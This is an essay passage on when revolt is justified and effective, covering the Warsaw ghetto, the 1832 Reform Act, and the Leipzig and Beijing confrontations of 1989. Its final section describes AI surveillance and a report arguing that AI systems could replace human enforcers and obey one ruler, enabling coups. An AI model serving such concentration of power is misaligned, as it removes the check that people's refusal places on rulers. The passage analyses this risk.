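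Neilsen warns that success could come to mean anything, and that people will define it afterwards to suit the result. Public Discourse (2023) comes close to this when it calls success a murky concept and counts Ukraine's survival as a success already achieved. Survival was a real achievement, but a test that people can apply only after a war cannot help anyone decide whether to fight. Resisters should be able to say beforehand what they hope to gain and why it is worth the deaths they expect.

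### Who bears the risk

Uniacke (2014), in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, argues that the requirement of a reasonable prospect of success applies to war because of what political leaders owe the people they govern. It does not apply to personal self-defence, which may be justified even when the chances are low. This explains why people admire someone who fights off a gang alone but would condemn a general who sent conscripts to certain death.

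A revolt can resemble either self-defense or a war led by a general. The ghetto fighters volunteered and could not conscript anyone, so their revolt was close to self-defense. Revolutionary leaders are often more like the general. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some force people to join, or provoke the government into brutality to win support. Such leaders take on a ruler's responsibilities and should have to meet the success condition as a ruler would.

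Even volunteers can expose others to danger. Lehnstaedt reports that some people in the bunkers panicked when fighters sought shelter there, because they feared the Germans would follow, while others begged the fighters to stay and protect them. *Moral considerations relating to criticism of the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising* reviews objections from a number of rabbis, so approval of the uprising has never been unanimous. The fighters' best defence is that the Germans were hunting for the bunkers anyway. ŻOB had also warned people the evening before the attack so that they could hide. The January fighters are harder to defend, because many of the 1,000 people killed in the square might otherwise have lived a few months longer.

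Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised the question of consent on a much larger scale. Many experts expected Kyiv to fall within a week. Neilsen argues that a population has the right to decide to fight for itself against the odds, and she points to the many Ukrainians who volunteered. Lang agrees that popular support matters, provided the government is honest with people about their chances. He adds that leaders should not accept mass slaughter unless surrender would probably also lead to slaughter or enslavement. His position is better, because a majority cannot consent on behalf of conscripts who do not want to fight.

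Buzar (2024), in *Do the Weak Have a Right to Fight the Strong*, drops the success condition when a state's survival is at stake and keeps it for every other goal. Buzar's example is Melos, a small Greek island that Athens ordered to join its alliance in 416 BC. The Melians could have kept their city by submitting. They refused, trusting in the gods and in help from Sparta that never came, and the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Buzar blames the Athenians for the massacre but thinks the Melian leaders failed their people. This is a fair judgement on leaders who made the decision in private talks. But Buzar treats the survival of a state and of its people as much the same thing, when a state can disappear while nearly everyone in it lives. In that case, its leaders need a better reason to fight than saving the state.

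### Judging the chances beforehand

The philosopher Allen Buchanan uses the term *Resolute Severe Tyranny* for the kind of government that people have most reason to overthrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, such a government persistently violates some basic human rights of large parts of the population, is wholly undemocratic, and cannot be moved by any attempt at reform. Violent revolution is hard to justify against a milder government, because strikes, protests or disobedience might still change it.

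This makes the success condition especially awkward for revolutionaries. A government that can ignore every protest can often crush a revolt too, so revolution tends to be least likely to work where it is most necessary. But a ruler may also refuse all reform because he is frightened and isolated, and such a ruler may fall quickly.

These cases are very difficult to tell apart in advance. Eckert describes how rebels in Sierra Leone came within twenty kilometres of the capital in 1995, before the government hired a South African company, Executive Outcomes, to fight for it. The rebels lost so much ground that they signed a peace agreement the next year. The company then left, as the agreement required, and the government had fallen by the following May. Anyone who estimated the rebels' chances in early 1995 would have been wrong within months, and wrong again after the peace.

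Rebels also struggle to judge their chances, which depend on how many others join them, because people under a tyranny hide what they think. Even good statistics on how often past campaigns succeeded could not establish the odds for a particular town on a particular day. Buchanan also distinguishes starting a revolution from joining one. Someone who would have been wrong to start a hopeless revolt may be right to join it once the killing has begun and his help might shorten it.

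Ignorance of the odds is not a reason to assume the best, so the condition is still useful, although some critics conclude that it is useless because nobody can know the odds. Frances Harbour, whom Buzar discusses, notes that a storm helped to save England from the Spanish Armada in 1588, and that the British would have been foolish to count on another against the Germans in 1940. Rebels who are unsure of their chances should be most cautious when other people will suffer for a mistake.

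### What poor odds take away

Sreenivasan's lone citizen under a tyranny has the liberty to revolt but lacks permission, because he has no hope of winning. The Warsaw uprising suggests that having no hope of winning does not always remove permission. Poor odds remove it mainly when a revolt would lead to the deaths of people who could otherwise have lived and who have not agreed to the risk. They matter much less when someone risks only his own life, and hardly at all when the government will kill the rebels anyway.

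Poor odds do not remove the liberty to resist. If they did, a government that had lost its authority could regain it by buying tanks, and its subjects would again have a duty to leave it in place. Spinoza, who equated right with power, could accept something like that, but anyone who distinguishes the two should not. Subjects who hold back from a hopeless revolt do so for the sake of the neighbours who would die in it, not because they owe the tyrant anything. If their chances improve, they may act without a new grievance, just as Locke's conquered Greeks needed only the power to throw off their rulers.

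## The Reform Act of 1832 and the threat of revolt

If Locke was right that a right to resist deters tyranny, the threat of revolt can restrain a government and benefit its subjects even if they never revolt. A much-studied example is the Great Reform Act of 1832, by which the British Parliament gave more men the vote after two years of riots and political deadlock.

### The crisis of 1830–32

Before 1832 at most 3 per cent of the English population could vote. Some boroughs had hardly any inhabitants left, and rich patrons in effect chose their members of Parliament. Birmingham, Leeds and Manchester had no members of their own. The Tories, who had governed for most of the previous quarter-century, opposed any change. The Whigs were mostly landed gentlemen too, but their leaders wanted to give votes to property owners and seats to the growing cities.

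In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began to destroy the threshing machines that were replacing them. Riots spread across southern and eastern England, and farmers received threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". The Duke of Wellington's Tory government fell in November, when the riots were at their worst, and the Whig Lord Grey became prime minister. Grey dealt harshly with the rioters. *Suffrage Reform and Financial Volatility* (Cox and Saiegh, 2021) reports that nearly 2,000 people stood trial and that courts sentenced 252 of them to death, although only 19 were hanged. Another 481 were sent to penal colonies in Australia. But Grey also told the House of Lords that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity for revolution".

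Grey's bill survived its first important vote in the Commons, in March 1831, by 302 to 301. He called an election and won a large majority, but the Lords rejected the bill that October. When they defeated it again the following May, Grey resigned and protests broke out in the industrial towns. King William IV tried to put Wellington back in office, gave up within days, and agreed to create as many new lords as Grey needed. The Lords then gave way. The Act roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4 and 6 per cent of the English population, but did not give the vote to the labourers who had rioted.

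### When revolt pays

The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites shared power in this period mainly because they were afraid of losing everything. In the simplest version of their model, a society has a rich minority and a poor majority. The rich receive a share θ of all income, so the poor receive 1 − θ. A revolution destroys a share μ of the economy, and the poor take everything that is left. Revolt pays them if

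1 − μ > 1 − θ,

which is the same as θ > μ. In other words, revolt pays when the rich have more than the revolution would destroy.

If θ is 0.6 and μ is 0.4, a revolution would raise the poor's share from 40 to 60 per cent of national income before the revolution and leave the rich with nothing. The rich would do better to give the poor 20 per cent of national income and keep 40 per cent. The poor would then have as much as they could win by fighting, without having to fight.

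This condition concerns profit, not justice. A majority could gain by robbing the rich even under a fair government, while a persecuted minority with a right to revolt could gain nothing by doing so.

### Why the rich offer votes and not just money

Paying the poor may not be enough to prevent a revolution, even though it seems simpler than giving up power, because the threat of revolution comes and goes. A bad harvest or a lost war may bring people together for a few months, but once they have gone home, the rich have no reason to keep paying them.

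Suppose that a revolution would give the poor 60 per cent of income every year, and that the rich can raise the poor's share from 40 to 65 per cent but will do so only in years when they feel threatened. If that happens one year in ten, the poor will average 42.5 per cent, so they do better to revolt while they have the chance. If the rich give them the vote instead, the poor majority can set the taxes and take 65 per cent every year. (This ignores people's preference for getting income sooner.) The rich would keep 35 per cent, whereas a revolution would leave them with nothing.

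Surprisingly, this means the poor may be less likely to get the vote if they are always dangerous. If the rich feel threatened nine years in ten, payments alone will give the poor an average of 62.5 per cent, which is better for them than a revolution, so the rich can keep power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, introduced a welfare state long before it became a democracy. The example is a little awkward because, by their own account, German men over 25 could already vote after 1870, although the parliament they elected could not appoint ministers.

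They also discuss South Korea and Taiwan, where governments afraid of communism redistributed land around 1950 and stayed undemocratic for decades afterwards. This suggests that land reform, like the vote, can be a promise people believe, since a government cannot easily take back a farm it has given away.

A government can sometimes take back the vote, although the model assumes that it cannot. In France, the revolution of 1848 led to universal male suffrage. In 1850 new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men, and a year later Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that people become harder to exclude once they have formed parties, which is reasonable, but the French voters did not have time to form them.

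The Act of 1832 fits the model badly. As Acemoglu and Robinson point out, giving votes to a few more people does not work as a promise to the poor in the model if the poor remain a minority of the electorate. The reformed Parliament passed a new Poor Law in 1834 that made many farm labourers worse off. The model fits the Reform Acts of 1867 and 1884 better. After the 1867 Act, working-class men made up most of the voters in every town constituency, and free schools, pensions and higher taxes on the rich followed over the next few decades.

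The reformers of 1832 were responding to a threat of revolt, and they seem to have wanted to separate the middle class from the poor so that a revolt would lack leaders and money. Shopkeepers got the vote, while the labourers who had posed much of the threat were imprisoned or transported to Australia.

### When revolt would probably fail

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a revolution always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with a chance *q*, and that failure leaves the poor with nothing. Revolt now pays only if

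*q*(1 − μ) > 1 − θ.

With θ at 0.6 and μ at 0.4, this becomes 0.6*q* > 0.4, so *q* must be more than two thirds. A revolt with an even chance of winning would not be worthwhile, and the rich would not have to concede anything to prevent it.

The rich could even take more. If a revolt has an even chance of success, it is worth 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent of income, to the poor. The rich could therefore cut the poor's share from 40 per cent to just above 30 per cent before the poor could expect to gain by revolting. If the chance were 5 per cent, the rich could cut it to just above 3 per cent.

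In this formula, extreme poverty always restores the threat of revolt eventually, because people who have nothing lose nothing if they fail. But failed rebels can lose more than their incomes, as the Swing trials showed. Suppose that punishment is as bad for the poor as losing a further 10 per cent of national income. At a 5 per cent chance of success, revolt offers them an average gain of 3 per cent (0.05 × 0.6) and an average punishment of 9.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.1). Revolt would not be worthwhile even if the rich already took everything. When *q* is low enough, then, the threat disappears however unequal the society is. A ruler who could keep *q* that low permanently, perhaps by automating his police, would not need to offer anyone the vote.

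The formula treats the poor as a single person, when each labourer would rather somebody else took the risk. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that rebels can refuse to share the proceeds with anyone who stayed at home. That works for seized land, but rebels who win freedom of speech cannot keep it from their neighbours. The formula also leaves out anger and honour, which can lead people to revolt even when they have no hope of gaining anything, as the Warsaw fighters did.

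Rulers also have to guess at *q*, and a frightened government may give way to a revolt that would have failed. The effect of the 1831 riots therefore depended on how dangerous they looked to people who had the vote.

### The riots and the election of 1831

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether the riots helped the reformers win. They mapped 2,818 Swing riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Most of the riots took place between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, the second of which was in effect a referendum on Grey's bill. The average share of a constituency's seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies rose from 42.9 per cent in the first election to 56.6 per cent in the second.

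Aidt and Franck found that each additional riot near a constituency raised the reformers' share of its seats by 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for how the constituency had voted before, its economy and the power of local patrons. They attribute 5.2 points of the national increase to the riots and call this about half, though it is closer to two fifths. The estimate rose to about three quarters of the increase when they compared constituencies that had more than one riot with similar ones that did not.

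Riots might have broken out mainly where voters were changing their minds about reform anyway. To deal with this, Aidt and Franck used the fact that the riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks, the village in Kent where they began. A town's walking distance from Sevenoaks affected how many riots it had, but should not otherwise have affected how its voters changed their minds. This method gave an effect of about 2.5 points per riot, enough to explain the whole increase. Two checks support this estimate. The riots do not predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect.

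They conclude that voters who saw the violence for themselves began to fear a revolution, and that without the riots the reformers would not have won their majority. They caution that the election was only one of five points at which the bill could have failed, and that it does not explain why the Whigs wanted reform. They think Parliament would have reformed itself eventually, but not in 1832.

*Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* (Saiegh 2024) disputes even the narrower claim about the majority. In the *Online Appendix*, Saiegh points out that constituencies in the same county are all about equally far from Sevenoaks, so they provide far fewer independent observations than there are constituencies. Once he allows for this, the simplest version of the Sevenoaks estimate is too uncertain to rule out that the riots had no effect. He accepts that the riots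 won the reformers some seats, probably between 25 and 30. Taking 26 seats from the government and giving them to its opponents would cut its majority by 52, but Grey won the votes on reform by an average of 96.5.

Saiegh is right that the Sevenoaks estimate is weak evidence, and his arithmetic makes it likely that the Commons would have passed the bill without the riots. But his widest count, which includes riots up to 50 kilometres away, attributes 46 seats to the riots. Without those seats, the average majority would have fallen from 96.5 to about 4, and a government that weak might not have been able to force the bill on the Lords and the king in May 1832. Both studies also compare places near the riots with places further away, so neither can measure the effect of a fear that the whole country shared.

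Cox and Saiegh looked for signs that investors feared a revolution. The price of government bonds fell by almost 12 per cent in 1830, and earlier researchers had taken such movements as a sign that the rich expected a revolution. But land, which revolutionaries would probably have seized, rose in price in both 1830 and 1831. Cox and Saiegh attribute the fall in bonds mainly to revolutions abroad and to doubts about who would govern Britain. These findings are good evidence that investors did not expect the regime to fall, but weaker evidence that there was no threat, because investors who expected Parliament to give way in time would also have kept their land.

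### Other reasons to extend the vote

Elites may have had reasons other than fear to extend the vote, such as party advantage. Acemoglu and Robinson reject this explanation for the Act of 1867, partly because the Conservatives who passed it lost the next election. That argument is weak, since politicians often miscalculate, and it does not apply to 1832. Tory patrons controlled more of the nearly empty boroughs than Whig patrons did, so the Whigs could expect to gain by abolishing them.

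Lizzeri and Persico argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that a majority of the elite may want more voters even if nobody is threatening them. When the electorate is small, politicians compete by doing favours for particular people, but as it grows they have to offer things that benefit many people at once, such as drains and clean water, and most of the elite would gain from these too. This may well explain why some of the rich supported reform, but not the conduct of the Lords, who fought the bill until the king agreed to create enough new peers to outvote them.

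Another explanation is that people with property feared the state more than they feared the poor. Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) that newly rich groups demand a share of power to stop rulers from taking their wealth. Cox, Fresh and Saiegh apply a similar idea to 1832 in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (2023), describing the Act as part of a Whig plan to control the Crown, which used jobs and pensions to buy support in Parliament.

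These explanations are compatible with a threat of revolt, and the long struggle over the bill suggests that different parts of the elite had different motives. The Whigs had wanted reform for years before the riots but could not get it until the Tories lost control, and the threat gave them an argument against the Lords. Evidence from other countries also suggests that fear played some part. According to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with a 75 per cent rise in the odds of suffrage reform in neighbouring countries. News of a revolution can spread hope as well as fear, but a country's own politics can hardly explain a revolution in a neighbouring country.

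Cox, Fresh and Saiegh also explain why disorder could lead to both reform and repression. English gentlemen had long opposed professional police because they thought a king would use them against Parliament. Once elected representatives controlled the money, that objection lost its force, and a law of 1835 required towns to set up police forces. By 1837 and 1838, towns that had seen Swing rioters within 10 kilometres were spending about 35 per cent more per head on police than other towns. The estimate is not very precise, but it points to a weakness in relying on the threat of revolt, since a badly frightened government may share power with some of its subjects and use their taxes to make the next revolt less likely to succeed.

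## Leipzig and Beijing in 1989 and the obedience of soldiers

The police forces that English towns set up after 1835 could protect the government only if constables obeyed orders. The soldiers, police and officials who carry out a ruler's orders are his *enforcers*. Their *defection* (refusing orders or changing sides) can bring down a government that no crowd could defeat in a fight. In 1989 the communist leaders of China and East Germany sent armed forces to stop huge peaceful demonstrations. In Beijing in June, the army killed hundreds of people at least. In Leipzig in October, the forces moved aside and let 70,000 people march.

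### La Boétie and Hume on borrowed power

Around 1550 Étienne de La Boétie, a French law student, asked in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* how whole nations could suffer under one tyrant "who has no other power than the power they give him". He blamed custom, but he also described a chain of favours. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder. Six hundred profit under them, and six thousand more under the six hundred, until millions have a small stake in the tyranny. He thought palace guards mattered little, since guards had killed more Roman emperors than they had saved. He believed a tyrant would fall without a fight if people stopped serving him.

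The chain of favours is the best part of the essay, but it makes the remedy look harder than La Boétie suggests. A tax collector who stops serving loses his income, and a peasant who stops paying has to face the tax collector. Neither gains much unless a great many others stop at the same time.

Two centuries later the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the argument its best-known form in *Of the First Principles of Government*. Because "Force is always on the side of the governed", rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. People obey because they think the government benefits them, or that it has a right to power and protects their right to property. Fear cannot be the original basis of a ruler's power, since a single man's strength reaches "but a small way" and a tyrant frightens people only if they expect others to obey him.

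Hume added that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", but he must have led his mamalukes (slave soldiers) or praetorian bands (the imperial guard) "like men, by their opinion". This weakens his claim that force is always on the side of the governed, which holds only if the soldiers count among the governed. If they are a separate body with their own pay and loyalties, the ruler needs their good opinion and can do without everyone else's. A ruler with machines for guards might not need even that. Locke made the people the judge of their rulers, but on Hume's account their judgement may have little effect until the soldiers share it.

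### Leipzig, 9 October

Demonstrators had been gathering in Leipzig on Monday evenings after prayers for peace. On Sunday 8 October the East German leader, Erich Honecker, told regional party secretaries by telegram to stop any further "riots" from the outset. The historian Hertle describes the local plan in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*. About 8,000 police, secret police, factory militia and soldiers were to keep a march from forming, while 5,000 party members and officials argued with the crowd. If a march formed anyway, the forces were to split it up, surround the pieces and arrest the ringleaders.

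The authorities openly threatened to use guns. Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall* reports that hospitals had cleared whole wards and stocked extra blood, and that people feared a massacre like the one in China. That afternoon, while the party was preparing to break up the march, the conductor Kurt Masur called three of its local officials to his home. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), they helped draft an appeal for calm that promised dialogue with the demonstrators and was broadcast on local radio and read out by clergy in the churches.

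Tens of thousands of people filled the centre within about 15 minutes, and by half past six more than 70,000 were marching. At 6.35 the interior minister agreed that the police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, could switch to protecting his own men. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party secretary, then ordered the forces to take no action unless somebody attacked them, and nobody did. Hackenberg had telephoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member in charge of security, to ask whether to break up the march at the main station as planned. By the time Krenz called back, the marchers had passed the station.

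Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the retreat. *October 9, 1989*, a page by Leipzig's Museum in der Runden Ecke, says Hackenberg revoked the order on his own because he could not reach Honecker. Krenz's supporters later credited Krenz, but his call came too late to change anything. Hertle's account seems the most accurate because it includes the minister's decision and gives the time. In both the museum's account and Hertle's, local officials began the retreat without an order from any party leader in Berlin.

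Nobody in Leipzig disobeyed an order to fire on the march, because the order never came, although people often remember it as the night when soldiers refused to shoot. The disobedience had happened earlier, in the factory militia, which were part-time units of workers whom the party had armed. Only one battalion turned up at full strength, and five companies had between 40 and 58 per cent of their men. The rest had stayed at home or joined the other side. According to a police report on morale from the next day, most officers thought police methods could no longer deal with the protests.

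The crowd made the plan unworkable without shooting, and no one in charge was prepared to give that order. Hertle thinks the crowd's unexpected size broke the commanders' will to act. Its size was surely important, but the police had been expecting up to 50,000 people, who would already have outnumbered them by six to one.

### Beijing, May and June

On 17 May, with students on hunger strike in Tiananmen Square and more than 1.2 million people on the streets, Deng Xiaoping called China's leaders to his house. Su reports in *Deadly Decision in Beijing* that two of the five members of the Politburo's Standing Committee supported martial law, two dissented, and the fifth hesitated before agreeing. The count hardly mattered, since Deng could in practice overrule them.

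The next afternoon Major General Xu Qinxian received orders to bring 15,000 men of the 38th Group Army, with 200 to 300 armoured vehicles, into the capital. He had come to the meeting from hospital, where he had just passed a kidney stone. *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (Human Rights in China, 2025), a transcript of his secret trial, records his account. He asked what the "other weapons" on the list were and learned that they were heavy machine guns. He objected that this was a political movement, that police should be enough, and that good and bad people were mixed in the crowds. He warned that anyone who carried out such an order might become a "sinner of history".

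Xu told his judges that the army as a unit should carry out the order but that he personally was unwilling to take part. This resembles Hobbes's rule that a subject may refuse to kill when his refusal does not endanger the state. Xu also passed the order on by telephone. *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (Torigian 2026) adds that fellow officers changed his mind the next day and that he began to prepare his troops, not knowing that his superiors had already decided to remove him. The 38th went to Beijing without him, and he served four years in prison.

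The army's first attempt to enter Beijing failed because tens of thousands of residents blocked the main junctions, according to *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014). One convoy of 10,000 soldiers stood for three days on Chang'an Avenue while students brought them food and took them to the toilet, lecturing them on the way there and back. The commanders began to worry about their men's loyalty and pulled them out.

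The leaders then had almost two weeks to prepare a second attempt. They kept the troops in camps outside the city, where the soldiers studied Deng's speeches and heard that a small minority was plotting to overthrow the party. They made officers of the 38th condemn their former commander. They mobilised between 180,000 and 250,000 troops from across the country. Seven retired generals signed a letter against using the army, but nobody could be sure that the copies in circulation were genuine. Zhang Gang, a party researcher who helped to spread the letter, says the leaders had cut off many of the telephones that senior officials used to speak to one another.

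In *Key Questions About the June 4 Massacre*, Wu (2018) dates the order to open fire to about nine in the evening on 3 June and traces it to Deng and a few other leaders. Wu, a historian who took part in the protests, thinks they had it delivered in person to leave no record. He told Jacobs and Buckley that the order did not specify whether to fire into the air or into the crowd. The troops had hardly any tear gas or shields. A man riding with the 38th remembered civilians throwing bricks and attacking vehicles with iron bars. He recalled that the soldiers, frightened and furious, fired first into the air and then at people, although "No one said to shoot".

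The government claimed the army had been putting down a violent rebellion. Wu found that 15 soldiers and officers died, all after one in the morning. Troops had shot the first civilian he could confirm about four hours earlier. Officials put the death toll at about 300, including soldiers. The historian Timothy Brook counted 478 dead at 11 hospitals and estimated about 2,800 for the whole city. Wu has investigated more than a hundred hospitals but still declines to estimate a total.

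Some officers avoided taking part. Xu Feng, who commanded a division of the 39th Group Army, heard about the bloodshed, kept his men in the eastern suburbs and pretended his radio had broken. This may have saved lives, but many other units reached the square.

### Why one army fired

Beijing's crowds were much larger than Leipzig's and just as peaceful until the shooting began, so neither size nor peacefulness explains the difference. It mattered more that Deng was willing to give the order and that other leaders would accept it from him. Torigian argues that generals who disliked martial law obeyed because Deng was a revolutionary elder with a military past, and because rejecting him would have meant rejecting the party they had given their lives to. They also knew that open resistance would bring worse punishment and might implicate others. Hume described both motives, fear and belief in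 a ruler's right to command, and belief mattered more to these generals. Honecker had no comparable hold over the officials in Leipzig, three of whom were already promising dialogue.

The Chinese leaders also benefited from having more time. When residents won over one set of soldiers, the commanders withdrew them and prepared another attempt. Officials in Leipzig had a few minutes to act before the march passed the station. Leipzig's militiamen also lived and worked among the marchers, while many of the troops in Beijing came from distant provinces.

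Legal limits on the army seem to have made little difference. East Germany's constitution gave the army only external duties, according to a text from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Army companies were still among the forces in Leipzig. The same text says that Krenz's government, which replaced Honecker's later in October, declined several offers of help from the Soviet commander in the country. IBTimes UK's *Berlin Wall* quotes the journalist Victor Sebestyen, who says that Mikhail Gorbachev told his generals to keep Soviet troops out. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but neither suggests that Soviet troops were likely to rescue the government.

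Xu Qinxian's case shows why one general's refusal achieves little. A ruler can replace one general overnight but not all of them at once, so each officer needs to know what the others will do before he risks prison. This is why a government in trouble cuts telephone lines and punishes the first officer who hesitates as a warning to the rest.

Obedient soldiers made the massacre possible, but they may not have saved the government. Su doubts the usual view that the party would have fallen if the soldiers hadn't fired. The movement had little organised support among workers and less among peasants, and he argues that party leaders were using the protests in their struggle over who would succeed Deng. He cites the historian Jeremy Brown, who thinks the occupation might have ended peacefully if the leaders had waited.

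### How often peaceful movements win

Two confrontations cannot show how much defection matters in general. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tried to find out by collecting data on campaigns that aimed to overthrow a government or free a territory. Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance* describes their dataset of 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. According to Wikipedia's *Erica Chenoweth*, 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

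Defection is part of the explanation. Nepstad (2012) cites a finding that nonviolent movements were 46 times more likely to succeed when security forces defected, whereas defection had no measurable effect on armed struggles. The figure probably compares odds rather than chances, because otherwise no movement could have had more than about a 2 per cent chance of winning without a defection. In terms of odds, a movement with a 10 per cent chance of winning would have about an 84 per cent chance once the forces defected. Defection can't account for all of that difference, because soldiers also desert a government when they can see that it is losing.

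Chenoweth (2020) argues in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* that peaceful movements cause defections because they attract more people from more parts of society. In Serbia in 2000, police disobeyed orders to shoot at demonstrators. Business owners and trade unions can also withdraw their support, as white businessmen did in South Africa after waves of strikes and boycotts. Soldiers have less reason to change sides when a movement is armed, since its members are trying to kill them.

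The comparison calls for caution because it depends on how researchers classify campaigns and which ones they include. A campaign counts as nonviolent if it relied overwhelmingly on peaceful methods, even if some of its members fought the police. Syria's 2011 uprising began with peaceful protests and became a civil war, so researchers have to decide whether to record a peaceful failure, a violent one or both. A peaceful movement that police break up in its first week may never grow large enough to enter the data, which would make peaceful methods look more successful than they are.

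The other reason is selection, since people may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest is hopeless. Suppose that any campaign, peaceful or violent, has a 60 per cent chance of success against a weak government and a 10 per cent chance against a ruthless one. If 80 per cent of peaceful campaigns face weak governments but only 30 per cent of violent ones do, their success rates will be 50 and 25 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan found almost exactly these rates, but in this example the choice of method has no effect on success.

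Chenoweth replies that nonviolent campaigns still do much better after allowing for the type of government, its repression and its military strength. Observers also tend to call a government weak only after it has fallen, as they did with Sudan's in 2019. Both points make it unlikely that selection explains the whole gap. But the main difference between Beijing and Leipzig was whether the leader was willing to order a massacre and able to get his generals to carry it out, which statistics on armies and constitutions can't easily measure.

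### Why they win less often now

Chenoweth's later data run to 2019 and include 565 finished campaigns. Of these, 51 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded and 26 per cent of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent of the time after 2010. The success rate of violent campaigns fell to 8 per cent, so nonviolent campaigns remained more successful even as both kinds became less likely to work. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* reports that mass movements demanding democracy have lost in about 90 per cent of cases since 2010. This does not contradict the 34 per cent, because it covers only movements for democracy.

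Governments may have learned how to keep their enforcers obedient. Waging Nonviolence (2017) summarises Chenoweth's earlier suggestion that rulers now work harder to keep elites loyal, divide movements from within and defend their own legitimacy. An infiltrator who provokes protesters into violence makes it easier for a policeman to hit them. Greater brutality does not seem to be the main cause. Peace Science Digest reports that mass killings of nonviolent movements had become rarer, although 92 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 had met some lethal violence, up from 80 per cent before.

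By 2020 Chenoweth mostly blamed the movements themselves for their falling success rate. At its peak, the average campaign of the 1990s involved 2.7 per cent of a country's population, while the average since 2010 has been 1.3 per cent. Recent movements also rely too much on demonstrations and too little on general strikes, which hurt a government more. The success rate may also have fallen partly because more campaigns are being started. Ninety-six nonviolent campaigns began in the 2010s, compared with 60 in the decade before. If the new ones included more that were small and hastily organised, the success rate would have fallen even if no government had become harder to overthrow.

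Soldiers and police still decide some of these contests within days. In Tanzania in October 2025, security forces shot people protesting against an election held while the main opposition leader was in jail, and President Samia Suluhu Hassan stayed in office. In Madagascar that same month, young people had been protesting over water and power cuts for more than two weeks when the army unit CAPSAT sided with them. President Andry Rajoelina fled the country, and Colonel Michael Randrianirina, a CAPSAT officer, became president within a week of the mutiny. Soldiers who can abandon one ruler can also choose the next, as CAPSAT had done before when it helped Rajoelina take power in 2009.

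## Automated enforcement and rulers who need fewer people

CAPSAT could bring down a president because he depended on soldiers who were free to abandon him. A ruler whose police and army consisted mostly of machines would depend on far fewer people. La Boétie, Hume and Spinoza assumed that one man is too weak to govern a country without the help of many people, and artificial intelligence (AI) may eventually make that assumption false.

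Several writers have argued since 2025 that AI could weaken revolt as a check on rulers. Their argument has five steps:

1. A ruler loses power when enough people stop cooperating with him.
2. AI surveillance can find the organisers of a revolt before they have gathered a crowd.
3. Machines can replace enforcers who might refuse orders.
4. Automated production can pay for a government that has few workers or taxpayers.
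5. Therefore a ruler who has such machines has less to fear from his subjects, and less reason to treat them well.

A government can get some of this technology without the rest. AI surveillance is already common and armed machines have begun to replace soldiers on some battlefields, but most governments still depend on their people's taxes.

### Finding organisers early

A revolt needs some people to start it and many more who expect others to join too. In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025), the American law professor Matthew Tokson describes how software can interfere with both. He cites estimates that China has more than half of the world's surveillance cameras. Many of them use facial recognition, which lets the authorities follow a person through a city and see whom he meets. In Xinjiang, where the government persecutes the Uyghurs, a Turkic people, cameras at checkpoints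 match faces to photographs that police took at compulsory "health checks". The system registers when a Uyghur reaches the edge of his neighbourhood. Some Uyghurs have to install an app that alerts police to Arabic script or Quran verses on their phones.

Secret police have always watched suspects, but they had to pay people to do it. Software makes it cheap to watch everyone, including people who are not yet suspects.

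Surveillance can make soldiers less likely to defect, even if it replaces none of them. If it helps the police arrest ten organisers in the first week, no crowd forms and no soldier has to decide whether to shoot. Surveillance can also make a government look gentler than it is, because a government that stops protests before they start does not need to break them up.

Tokson cites early evidence that fewer people protest once public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance. This fits the argument, but a government that buys such systems may tighten censorship or jail its opponents at about the same time, so the cameras may not explain the whole decline. Surveillance is also less useful against a revolt that needs little organising. People in Leipzig already knew where to go on a Monday evening, and arresting a few leaders might not have kept them at home. Cameras could have identified them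 afterwards, though, and people who knew that might have stayed away.

### Replacing enforcers who might refuse

In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Staff and members of parliament barricaded the doors and pushed back the soldiers, who did not fire. One soldier aimed his rifle at an opposition spokeswoman who had tried to grab it. He retreated when she asked if he wasn't ashamed, and Tokson points out that a machine would have felt no shame.

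He adds that a commander with an automated force has fewer officers to win over and leaves fewer witnesses who might later reveal what they saw. At the extreme, one person could dominate an area without any human allies.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, extends this argument to the whole state. Even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. Forethought argues that AI systems better than the best human experts could replace these people and obey one person or a small group. It does not expect such obedience by default, because there will be pressure to make military and government systems follow the law. But leaders have obvious reasons to want personal obedience, and in a war or other emergency they may get it with little scrutiny.

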